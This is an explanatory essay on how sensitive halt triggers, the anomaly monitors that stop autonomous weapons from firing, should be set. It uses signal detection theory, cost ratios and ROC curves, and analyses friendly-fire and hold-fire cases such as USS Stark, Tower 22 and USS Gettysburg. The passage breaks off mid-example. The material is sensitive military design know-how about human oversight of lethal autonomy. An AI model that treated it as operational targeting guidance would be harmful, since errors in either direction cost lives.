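# Setting the Sensitivity of Halt Triggers in Autonomous Weapons

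## What a halt trigger does and the two ways it can be wrong

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on autonomous weapons, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. (In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).) Engineers can build such a weapon with a halt trigger, a part that stops an engagement when it detects an anomaly and holds fire until a human or a set rule lets the weapon resume. An anomaly is a condition that makes the weapon's picture of its target or surroundings unreliable. The trigger can fail by stopping an attack when nothing is wrong, perhaps while real enemy drones approach, or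 by letting the weapon fire when the picture is wrong.

Very little literature deals specifically with halt triggers. The nearest general equivalent in engineering is runtime monitoring, which *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines as observing a system while it operates and determining whether it meets specifications that its designers set beforehand. A monitor can detect a violation without stopping the system. In the survey behind *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), which had 34 respondents and did not concern weapons, the most common response to a violation was to notify a human operator, at 30%. Handing control to the operator came second at 20%, and other respondents had systems that acted or changed their mission on their own. The closest text on weapons is an article by the independent researcher Burak Oktenli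 for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. It proposes a design for which actions a weapon's software should still permit once jamming or a lost link has degraded its evidence, and it reports no trials.

A halt trigger also changes what the human operator does. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes three kinds of machine. Semi-autonomous machines perform a task and then wait for approval, supervised machines continue unless a human intervenes, and fully autonomous machines operate without a human who can intervene in time. A supervised weapon with a halt trigger switches between the first two modes. It runs by itself while conditions look normal and waits for approval when they don't, so a human doesn't have to notice the problem first. Scharre points out that a supervisor may learn of a failure only after it has happened, and that the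 damage a system can do depends partly on the time between the failure and the correction. A trigger is less useful on a weapon whose operator approves every shot, as the operators of Anduril's Altius drones reportedly do, although according to Just Security those drones could run the whole mission alone.

### One engagement, step by step

A missile battery might be defending an air base against attack drones at night while the base's own aircraft return from a mission. Because the drones arrive in large numbers, the crew has put the battery in an automatic mode, which is designed for raids that would overwhelm human operators. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) dates such modes to the 1980s, when the US Army introduced the Patriot missile system and the Navy introduced the Aegis system for ships. Both systems can also revert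 quickly to human control, which Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. The crew at this base has reason to keep the battery in automatic mode because of the size of the raid, but also has reason to take it out of that mode because friendly aircraft are returning.

This battery is imaginary, but the danger to returning aircraft is real. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado on its way back to base, killing both crew members. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier in the Red Sea. In March 2026 three American F-15s fell to Kuwaiti fire. Days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) reported that most observers blamed a Patriot battery but one newspaper's sources blamed a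 Kuwaiti fighter, so that case may not belong with the other two.

The engagement begins with radar returns. Software links those that seem to belong to one moving object into a track, then classifies the track. In the Tornado case, the Patriot software analysed speed, range, altitude, angle of descent, and the fact that the aircraft was one of a pair, according to *Lessons learned* on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. The software also took account of IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system in which a friendly aircraft automatically replies to a signal from a ground station. The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display. The battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew.

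At this point an ordinary automatic system is ready to fire. The halt trigger adds a step by computing an anomaly score, a number that expresses how abnormal the situation looks. The classifier labels the track "attack drone", and the score measures how far the inputs behind that label have departed from normal. Halting whenever the classifier's own confidence drops would not be a reliable substitute, because a classifier can be most confident on an input it should not be classifying. Scharre describes a study in which image-recognition networks were given pictures that a person would see as static or wavy lines, and identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Those were image classifiers from around 2015, so the figure is not evidence about radar.

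The trigger then compares the score with the threshold. If the score is higher, the trigger halts the engagement and the track goes to an operator, who can call the attack off or give re-authorization, a human decision that allows a halted engagement to continue. Otherwise, the battery fires. All of this must happen quickly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and according to The Cove, three minutes passed between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft.

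The score may rise if the battery loses its data link to other units, and with it the reports that show where friendly aircraft are. It may also rise if the enemy jams the radar or feeds it false signals that imitate a real object, or if the identification equipment fails, in which case the battery gets no reply from either a friendly pilot or an enemy drone. The Department of Defense directive gives a broader list of what can make a weapon fail, including software errors, decoys and situations nobody anticipated.

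Two of these conditions were part of the Gettysburg's troubles. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, recounts that Link 16, the network that connects the ships and jets, had been degrading for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had been failing too. The crew believed that both systems were working and that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on the ship's system as "unknown", and the ship fired at both and hit one. A halt trigger that monitored the link and the IFF might have detected these faults. But people fired those missiles, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, none of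 which an equipment monitor would fix.

### The four outcomes

In any engagement an anomaly is either present or absent, and the trigger either halts or doesn't. For the battery at the air base that gives four outcomes:

| | Anomaly present | No anomaly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Trigger halts** | Correct halt: the data link has failed, and the battery holds fire on a "drone" until an operator has checked it | False halt: everything works, the track is a drone, and the battery stops anyway |
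| **Trigger does not halt** | Missed anomaly: the data link has failed, and the battery fires on a "drone" that may be a returning aircraft | Correct continuation: everything works, and the battery fires on a drone |

The term "false alarm" can confuse readers who know air defence, where the aim is to detect enemies and a false alarm is a threat that turns out to be harmless. The Ministry of Defence summary uses the term this way when it notes that the Patriot crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. A halt trigger is meant to detect anomalies, so its false alarm is an unnecessary halt. Shooting down the Tornado was a false alarm in the crew's sense, but for a halt trigger it counts as a miss. The terms "false halt" and "missed anomaly" avoid this confusion.

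The columns of the table also sort engagements by whether the picture was reliable, which is slightly different from whether the target was an enemy. Suppose the link fails and the next track really is a drone. Halting is still correct, because the battery had no good grounds for telling the drone from a friendly jet, even though the drone may get through and hit a hangar. Likewise, a trigger can miss an anomaly and the battery can still destroy a drone, so no one notices the mistake. Grading a trigger therefore requires knowing what state the sensors and links were in at the time, as well as what damage was done.

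The Tornado case shows how hard it can be to say what a trigger would have done. The battery lacked its own communications equipment, which was still in transit, and the codes for one of the IFF modes that all coalition aircraft used. A trigger that treated either gap as an anomaly would have halted the engagement. That might well have saved the aircraft, because the board of inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the track as its flight path changed. But the same trigger would also have halted for a genuine anti-radiation missile, and for every other track until the equipment and codes arrived. The board also blamed the classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were far broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's descent met those criteria, so a trigger that checked only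 for unusual tracks could have given it a low score and let the engagement continue.

### Sensitivity and detector quality

A trigger's sensitivity is how readily it halts the weapon. Lowering the threshold raises the sensitivity. Detector quality is how well the anomaly score separates real anomalies from normal conditions, regardless of where the threshold is set. It is usually measured by d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, the statistical study of distinguishing signals from noise. That theory also calls d′ "sensitivity", which is a different meaning from the one used here.

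In the simplest version, the scores from normal engagements form a bell curve around one average, and the scores from engagements with an anomaly form a second bell curve, equally wide, around a higher average. Then

d′ = (average score with an anomaly − average score without one) / standard deviation.

The curves overlap because some normal engagements look strange and some anomalies look ordinary, so no threshold can sort them all correctly. The table below illustrates this with two invented triggers. Normal scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and anomalous scores average 2 for the weaker trigger and 3 for the better one.

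| Threshold | Normal engagements halted (both triggers) | Anomalies missed, d′ = 2 | Anomalies missed, d′ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% | 7% |
| 2.0 | 2% | 50% | 16% |

Each column shows how the results change with the threshold. Raising it from 1.0 to 2.0 spares the battery most of its false halts, but the weaker trigger then misses half of all anomalies. Each row shows the effect of a better detector, which misses fewer anomalies for the same number of false halts. Real scores may not form bell curves, in which case the percentages would differ, but the trade-off remains wherever the two sets of scores overlap.

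Eliminating either error completely requires a threshold so high that the trigger never halts or so low that the battery never fires without a human. The Department of Defense directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, so this safety goal does not mean never engaging. Reducing both errors together requires improving d′, which usually takes better sensors, another source of information or new software. A crew under attack can't make those improvements overnight, but it may be able to change the threshold.

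The right threshold also depends on the base rate, which is the share of engagements in which an anomaly is present, and the cost ratio, which is the cost of a missed anomaly divided by the cost of a false halt. Operators mostly notice the share of true halts, which is the fraction of the battery's halts in which an anomaly was present. The working threshold can also change through threshold drift, a series of small adjustments that nobody decided on as a whole.

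### Full stop, pause and reduced mode

A halt can be a full stop, a pause or a reduced mode. A full stop ends the engagement, and an operator who still wants to attack must begin a new one. A pause keeps the engagement open until it is re-authorized or a set rule lets it resume. American policy accepts either of these, since a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's intentions must terminate it or obtain operator input before continuing. In a reduced mode, the weapon loses permission to fire but keeps sensing and tracking. Oktenli's Modern War Institute article argues for designing this mode before the mission, so that a weapon loses only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It might still navigate, hold a track and relay data.

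At the air base, pausing while continuing to track the drone has advantages over a full stop. The operator has a live track to examine, and the battery can fire soon after re-authorization without having to find the drone again. Continued tracking can also be enough to correct the classification. The Tornado board's view that delay would probably have changed the classification depends on the radar continuing to track while the crew waits.

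A pause works only if the weapon can reach someone who can respond. The battery's crew is close by, but a munition far from its operator may have no way to reach them. Work gives the example of the LOCAAS, an American loitering weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. A data link would have let it request operator input, but would have added cost and a new vulnerability. The Pentagon never fielded the weapon because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high. There can also be too little time for a pause. Work describes a bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds its own target vehicle within seconds, so approving every attack would take 40 operators.

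The form of the halt also determines what happens when nobody makes a decision. Marine Corps Times reports that on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, a call of "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit, yet the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. During a delay like that, a supervised weapon can keep firing, while a paused weapon keeps its missiles in their launchers, which protects a returning jet but does not stop a drone.

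## What a false halt and a missed anomaly cost

A false halt costs whatever the delay costs. When no anomaly is present, the weapon's picture is reliable, so the object it was about to attack is very probably a real target, and the halt gives that target more time. How much harm this does depends on how long re-authorization takes, how long the weapon can afford to wait, and what else could stop the attack. The affordable wait, or slack, is shorter than the time until impact, because the weapon also needs time to launch and to reach its target. As a rough formula,

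cost of a false halt = chance that re-authorization takes longer than the slack × chance that nothing else stops the attack × harm the attack does.

The formula leaves out the operator's own time, and also the way that frequent false halts change how operators treat the trigger.

### Where waiting is expensive and where it is nearly free

A false halt in a last-ditch defence leaves almost no time to recover. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark from 22.5 nautical miles away, and the first arrived about two minutes later, according to an analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute. It covered a nautical mile every five or six seconds. Stark carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot at incoming missiles automatically. If such a gun can hit a missile only within the last mile, an operator has about five seconds to notice a halt, work out what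 caused it and re-authorize. Nobody can do that reliably, so a false halt at that point is nearly as bad as having no gun.

A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it attacks, is at the other extreme if its target is a parked radar truck. Nothing is flying towards the operator, so a halt mostly just uses fuel, and another pass with the camera may give a better picture. Waiting is riskier if enemy defences could shoot the munition down or the truck could drive away. A halt does serious harm when the fuel is about to run out, because the choice is then between attacking and losing the munition without having attacked.

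The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes operators take 30 seconds on average to answer, with exponentially distributed response times, so many answers come quickly and a few take very long.

| Weapon | Slack | Chance the answer comes too late | Chance nothing else stops the attack | Average loss, as a share of the full harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-ditch gun | 5 seconds | 85% | 80% | 68% |
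| Longer-range missile battery | 90 seconds | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Loitering munition, parked target | 20 minutes | practically zero | does not matter | practically zero |

Faster operators help the missile battery far more than the gun. If the average answer takes 15 seconds, the battery's chance of a late answer drops from 5% to about 0.2%, but the gun's drops only from 85% to 72%. For the gun, it makes more sense to check earlier, while the incoming missile is still miles away.

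The battery's figure also holds only if the operator has one halt to deal with. Unusual weather might raise the anomaly score of every track in a raid without making any of them unreliable. If 20 tracks halt together and each takes 30 seconds to review, the last one waits ten minutes, and only the first three get an answer within the battery's 90 seconds. So a false halt that does little harm on its own can do much more in a raid, when crews most want the automatic mode.

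### Holding fire: USS Stark and Tower 22

People made the decisions on USS Stark, at the Tower 22 outpost in Jordan and on the cruiser USS Gettysburg, so these cases show the harm each error can cause but not how well a halt trigger would perform.

On 17 May 1987, Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf, outside the war zones that Iran and Iraq had declared. The formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) later released, gives a minute-by-minute account of the attack. At 9:03 p.m. an Iraqi jet was 43 nautical miles away, and a radar operator asked permission to send it the standard radio warning. The tactical action officer, who was running the watch, answered "No, wait". At 9:05 the jet turned towards the ship, and nobody in the combat information centre noticed. The jet fired its first missile at 9:07. In the same minute, the officer saw the turn and had someone call the captain, who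 was not on the bridge and did not answer in his cabin.

At 9:08 Stark sent two radio warnings. A sailor took about 45 seconds to go up on deck and arm the launchers for chaff, material that confuses a missile's radar. The first missile hit at 9:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later. The ship had not fired a weapon or used a countermeasure, and 37 of its crew died.

The crew had expected the jet to fly past, as it would have on most evenings. Iraq had flown about 330 such missions in the previous nine months, according to the U.S. Naval Institute analysis, and its aircraft passed over American warships every day. A rule of holding fire on Iraqi aircraft would have been correct for nearly all of those flights. Iraq was also practically an ally, and American commanders wanted to avoid shooting down one of its jets by mistake. But the rules of engagement allowed Stark to defend itself before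 being hit, and they stated that the Americans did not intend "to absorb a first attack".

A crew can still prepare to defend their ship while holding fire. Three days earlier, another Iraqi jet had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. At 39 miles the crew asked the jet to identify itself, and while waiting for an answer they turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher rail and armed the chaff. The jet never turned towards the ship and the crew didn't fire, but their preparations had shortened the time they would have needed to respond to an attack. A halt trigger that pauses the weapon with its missile ready would likewise increase the slack, so the same false halt would do less harm.

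It is less certain that similar preparations would have saved Stark. The missiles came in near the edge of the Phalanx's coverage, and the investigation found that the crew had not fired the gun for training or calibration since 22 March. According to the Naval Institute analysis, chaff had a better chance and might have worked even if the crew had launched it very late.

The Iraqi pilot made the opposite error. He believed he was firing at an Iranian oil tanker, according to a U.S. Navy history of the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It* quoted the Pentagon's account that he felt sure the ship was inside Iran's exclusion zone and was therefore Iranian or helping Iran. Stark's crew suffered both from his wrong identification and from the Americans' decision to hold fire, which rested on an assumption that had usually been right.

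Tower 22 at first looked like a purer case of wrongly holding fire, but preliminary findings soon cast doubt on this. On 28 January 2024 a drone hit the outpost, killing three American soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day two officials said the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time, according to The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*. Officials quoted in a later article on UAS Vision, a site that covers drones, thought the attacker had flown too low for anyone to detect it.

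The Army's investigation doesn't quite match either version. According to a Washington Post account of the investigation carried by Stars and Stripes (2025), the radar did show an unknown object at 5:31 a.m. The watch team and a powerful camera were following the American drone as it came in to land. The investigators concluded that nobody had questioned or assessed the unknown object. Soldiers on the watch said they hadn't seen a drone on their screens, only two objects that they took to be birds or too far away to matter. The returning drone seems to have distracted the crew, but the investigators did not conclude that the crew mistook one drone for the other.

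Tower 22 also had no weapon that could shoot a drone down. Its only defences against drones were electronic systems for disabling them or pushing them off course, and four months earlier Army Central had turned down a request for something stronger. The attack is therefore weak evidence about the harm caused by holding fire. It is better evidence about the middle term of the formula, the chance that something else limits the harm. The four minutes between the radar contact and the explosion were enough to order people to take cover, but nobody gave the order until the drone had hit. A halt trigger on a defensive weapon could sound a take-cover alarm whenever it halts the weapon. Fewer people would then die because of false halts, but the alarms would repeatedly wake a base full of tired soldiers.

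### Firing: USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group. On the night of the 21st the group attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded earlier than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes and had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

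As the American jets returned, the cruiser had other problems besides its faulty data link and IFF. A helicopter was landing on board, which required the crew to reduce the ship's main radar coverage until shortly before the engagements. The radar plane overhead had trouble with its own radar. The watch in the combat information centre also changed during this time, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault.

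The first jet was an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft and was approaching the carrier to land. Gettysburg's crew mistook it for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The two aviators saw the cruiser launch a missile and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it changed course towards them. They ejected and survived. About a minute later, the crew of a second F/A-18F, which had just taken fuel from the first, saw another missile turn towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) puts the distance at about 100 feet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to *Five minutes of chaos*.

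In findings the Navy released in December 2025, investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Some of the warnings came too late for the first jet. The group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on the supposed cruise missile at 11:25 p.m. GMT, and the cruiser fired its two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

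The finding about time matters because a pause would have been risky. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023. If the track had been a missile like the ones that hit Stark, a minute of checking could have taken up half of its flight time. The investigators still thought the group had enough time to discover the mistake. A halt would have been most valuable between the two launches, when the second jet's crew was still in danger and there was already a mistake for an operator to discover.

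The Navy did not disclose the value of the lost jet, but it valued another F/A-18F that the same squadron lost in May 2025 at $60 million. It has also spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system since the shootdown. That money is only partly a cost of the error, because officials who briefed reporters said the IFF problem existed across the fleet and would have needed fixing anyway.

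### Deaths, trust and escalation

The loss of an aircraft is often the least of the harm a missed anomaly can do. Military jets have ejection seats, and no aircrew died when at least four American fighters were lost to apparent friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war. Official findings on those losses are limited. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, said in its statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three F-15Es during an Iranian attack and that the cause was under investigation. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), CENTCOM would not comment on reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

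The fourth loss, an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, followed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to the preliminary assessment reported by Slayton (2026) in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. The full investigation is still under way. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, reports that the Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", and lists the 2003 Patriot shootdowns among earlier examples. None of the official statements describes what the shooters saw or how long they had to decide, so these cases add to the count of losses but do not help explain them.

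The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) covers the cruiser USS Vincennes's shooting down of an airliner on 3 July 1988, which killed all 290 people on board. This was less than fourteen months after the attack on Stark, and the Navy had modified its rules of engagement in between. The two incidents show that the same navy, in the same waters, was harmed when it hesitated to fire and later killed civilians when it fired, though the order of events doesn't prove that one disaster led to the other.

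The effect of lost trust is harder to estimate. After the Gettysburg shootdown, accounts by the aircrew appeared on social media, and the investigators explained that the aviators were upset because they saw no one acting to prevent a repeat. Pilots have to fly within range of the escorts' missiles every time they land on a carrier. If they stop trusting an automatic weapon, their commander may have to switch it to manual approval or keep friendly aircraft out of its way. Either choice slows the defence or thins it out. One missed anomaly can therefore do the same harm as a false halt in many later engagements. No one appears to have measured the size of this effect.

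Escalation is the consequence that varies most. Firing on the wrong ship or aircraft can start or widen a war, but usually doesn't. According to the Naval Institute analysis, political restraints kept the United States from retaliating against Iraq for the 37 deaths on Stark. In 1898, however, an explosion in the battleship Maine's own magazine helped start the Spanish-American War because Americans blamed Spanish saboteurs. Both outcomes depended on what people believed and on the politics of the moment, which no sensor on a weapon can measure.

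This makes averages unreliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a mistaken shot destroys a $60 million aircraft and has a small chance of starting a war that costs $1 trillion. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, it adds $10 million to the average cost, for a total of $70 million. If it is 1 in 1,000, it adds $1 billion, for a total of $1.06 billion, about 15 times as much. Nobody has enough data to choose between these estimates. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, an analyst would need a record of about 3,000 similar incidents that did not lead to war.

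A short record is also likely to understate the cost of escalation. If the true chance of war is 1 in 1,000 per incident, there is a 95% probability that 50 incidents will include no war at all. The average of their recorded costs will then leave out nearly all of the real average. It is more honest to give the escalation cost as a range, or to keep it out of the average and separately restrict where the weapon may fire without a human. With a single number, the cost ratio, and therefore the threshold, would depend on a guess.

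Holding fire can lead to escalation too. The deaths at Tower 22 led to vows of retaliation, and a government whose ship has been hit may feel forced into a response it would not have made if the defence had worked. The risk of escalation belongs on both sides of the cost ratio, although the two risks may not be equal.

### Which error is worse, and for whom

Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger, experienced one of these errors during a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was, so he authorized his men to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from this that machines should not make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. His argument is about whether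 a machine should decide at all, but it also supports a very sensitive trigger wherever civilians and soldiers mix.

Ramos's own story complicates the case, because a human authorized the wrong shot. Re-authorization gives a person the chance to catch an error, but that person may be looking at the same bad information. Ramos also thinks that software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions, much as a halt trigger does, might have changed the outcome. But by his account all his inputs agreed, so a trigger that looks for disagreement between sources could have given that engagement a low anomaly score.

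Some deaths also support the opposite view, which favours firing. The Naval Institute analysis attributes the attack on Stark partly to a peacetime habit of restraint, which sends crews into danger unready to fight. Counting the people at risk can support this view. Stark had 222 sailors aboard, and an F/A-18F carries two people. If a track were equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, and holding fire meant that the missile would hit, the count would favour firing. But the two are rarely equally likely. Close to a carrier recovering its aircraft, most approaching tracks may be friendly, and then the count can favour waiting.

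Counting also ignores that the two errors are not equally easy to correct. An operator who has halted a shot can still take it while there is time, but once a missile is in the air, there may be only seconds to undo the mistake. The cause of a missed anomaly can also persist. If the IFF has failed, the next friendly jet will look as suspicious as the last, and Gettysburg fired at its second jet within about a minute of the first. This fits Scharre's argument that the damage depends partly on how long a failure goes uncorrected.

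Slack and the presence of friendly or civilian traffic are better guides to which error is worse than whether the fighting is on land or at sea. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in places with little clutter, such as high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace, but this does not always mean that triggers can safely be less sensitive at sea than in a city. In the Red Sea, the sky around Gettysburg was confusing for reasons that had little to do with clutter. Friendly jets were coming home through the same air that enemy missiles would use, and the equipment for telling them apart was failing. A false halt is probably worse when there are five seconds of slack and no friendly aircraft nearby, while a missed anomaly is almost certainly worse when there are twenty minutes of slack and a street full of people.

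People can agree on all of this and still disagree about the setting, because the two errors harm different people. When a defensive weapon halts falsely, the harm falls on its crew and those they protect. When it misses an anomaly, the harm usually falls on outsiders, such as the aviators returning to the Truman, the Americans over Kuwait or the passengers on Flight 655. A crew that thinks mainly of its own survival therefore has a reason to want low sensitivity, while pilots who must fly past the weapon have a reason to want high sensitivity. With the loitering munition, the operator loses little by waiting, and any civilians near the truck may benefit greatly. The law of war limits how far a commander may trade such people's lives for military advantage, regardless of how the total harms compare.

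Stark is partly an exception, because the sailors who died belonged to the ship that held fire. But the officers who made the decisions survived, and many of the victims were in their sleeping quarters. The three people killed at Tower 22 were engineers asleep in their housing units. They had no part in the night watch or in Army Central's decision to refuse the base a better air defence system.

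Punishment gives the people in charge a reason to avoid both errors. *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Stark's captain and tactical action officer faced the end of their Navy careers after failing to defend the ship. The captain of Gettysburg left his command about a month after firing on the jets, although The Washington Times reports that he had completed a standard two-year tour. The Army told one bereaved family that four officers faced discipline over Tower 22. A reprimand can make an officer more careful about either mistake, but losing a career is far less serious than losing a life, and the officer's fear of a particular reprimand may not match the danger to the people who would be hit.

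## How the threshold follows from costs, probabilities and detector quality

A crew under attack and a pilot flying home past the battery would choose different thresholds. We can't calculate whose fears should count, but once someone supplies a cost for each error and a base rate, a short derivation gives the threshold with the lowest average cost.

### From costs to a probability

Suppose that, given everything the trigger has measured, the probability of an anomaly in the current engagement is q. Let C_FH be the cost of a false halt and C_MA the cost of a missed anomaly. A halt is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so halting costs (1 − q) × C_FH on average. Letting the weapon fire costs q × C_MA on average. Halting is therefore cheaper when

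q × C_MA > (1 − q) × C_FH,

which rearranges to

q > C_FH / (C_FH + C_MA).

If a missed anomaly is 20 times as bad as a false halt, the trigger should halt when the probability of an anomaly is above 1/21, or 4.8%. It should therefore halt even when there is a 95% chance that nothing is wrong. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an everyday equivalent, in which a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. For a last-ditch gun with five seconds of slack, a false halt may be the worse error. If it is twice as bad as a missed anomaly, the trigger should halt only when the probability of an anomaly is above 67%.

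The costs of a false halt and a missed anomaly affect the threshold only through their ratio, so multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged. Whoever sets the threshold therefore only has to decide how many false halts they would accept to prevent one missed anomaly, without putting a dollar value on an aircraft or a hangar.

The derivation assigns zero cost to the two correct outcomes, but they do have costs. For example, when the data link has failed and the battery correctly holds fire, the drone may still get through. We can account for these costs by defining C_MA as the cost of firing during an anomaly minus the cost of halting during one, and C_FH as the cost of halting in normal conditions minus the cost of firing in them. If firing during an anomaly has an average cost of 21 and the delay from halting has a cost of 1, then C_MA is 20.

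Elkan warns against measuring some entries from one baseline and some from another, a mistake that appears in a widely used dataset on bank loans. For a weapon, the same mistake would be to count a drone's destruction as a benefit of firing and its escape as a cost of halting. That doubles C_FH and, in the worked example below, would raise the share of missed anomalies from 29% to 42%.

### From a probability to a score

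The likelihood ratio connects the anomaly score to q. It is how many times more often a given score occurs in engagements with an anomaly than in normal ones. On a graph of the two bell curves, it is the height of the anomaly curve divided by the height of the normal curve at that score. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of an anomaly after seeing the score are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If p is the base rate, the odds beforehand are p / (1 − p). Substituting this into the halting rule gives the critical likelihood ratio:

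β* = ((1 − p) / p) × (C_FH / C_MA).

The trigger should halt the weapon when the likelihood ratio is above β*. β* is higher when anomalies are rare, so the trigger needs stronger evidence to halt, and lower when misses are more harmful. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the formula for β* to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for signal detection theory. Commercial weather forecasters adopted it in the 1970s.

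The National Academies' *Appendix D* gives the same condition for medical tests. At the best cut-off, the height of the curve for sick patients multiplied by p and the cost of a miss equals the height of the curve for healthy patients multiplied by 1 − p and the cost of a false positive. For a halt trigger, raising the threshold slightly from its best value would therefore add as much cost in missed anomalies as it saved in false halts.

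A single threshold on the score is the best rule only if higher scores always mean higher likelihood ratios. That holds when the two bell curves are equally wide. In *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, a paper written under a NASA contract, O'Brien and Feldman caution against simply assuming equal width. If anomalous scores are more spread out, very low scores are suspicious too, because hardly any normal engagement scores that low. False radar signals without the usual noise might produce such a score. The trigger would then also need to halt below a second, lower threshold.

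### The ROC curve

Each threshold determines the share of normal engagements the trigger halts and the share of anomalies it catches. Plotting the first share horizontally and the second vertically for every possible threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A trigger that never halts is at the bottom left corner, and one that always halts is at the top right. The curve between them bows towards the top left, and bows further as d′ rises. If the score contains no information, the curve is a straight line between the two corners.

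With d′ = 2, lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.0 catches another 34% of anomalies and halts another 14% of normal engagements. Lowering it further to 0.5 catches only another 9% of anomalies and halts another 15% of normal engagements. The curve flattens as the threshold falls. Its slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold, so the best threshold is where the slope equals β*.

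The curve also separates detector quality from the choice of threshold, which a single pair of error rates can't do. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with mammograms. At one threshold, radiologists catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women. At a more lenient one, they catch 95% and wrongly flag 50%. If the bell curves are equally wide, both pairs correspond to a d′ of about 1.7, so neither reflects a better way of reading the images. Anyone comparing two halt triggers should ask for both curves, because a supplier's single pair of rates may reflect a threshold that doesn't suit the buyer.

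An Air Force study from the 1970s, reviewed by Swets and colleagues, shows what can happen when nobody controls the threshold. Researchers took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, a magnetic method. Some technicians reported cracks in almost none of the sound metal, and others in nearly all of it. Because people were interpreting the displays, the study is weak evidence of how a computed threshold would behave. But it suggests that crews might vary as widely if each could set the trigger by feel.

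### A worked example

Take the weaker of the two invented triggers from earlier, with d′ = 2 and normal scores averaging 0. Suppose that the base rate is 2%, a false halt costs 1 and a missed anomaly costs 20. Then

β* = (0.98 / 0.02) × (1 / 20) = 2.45.

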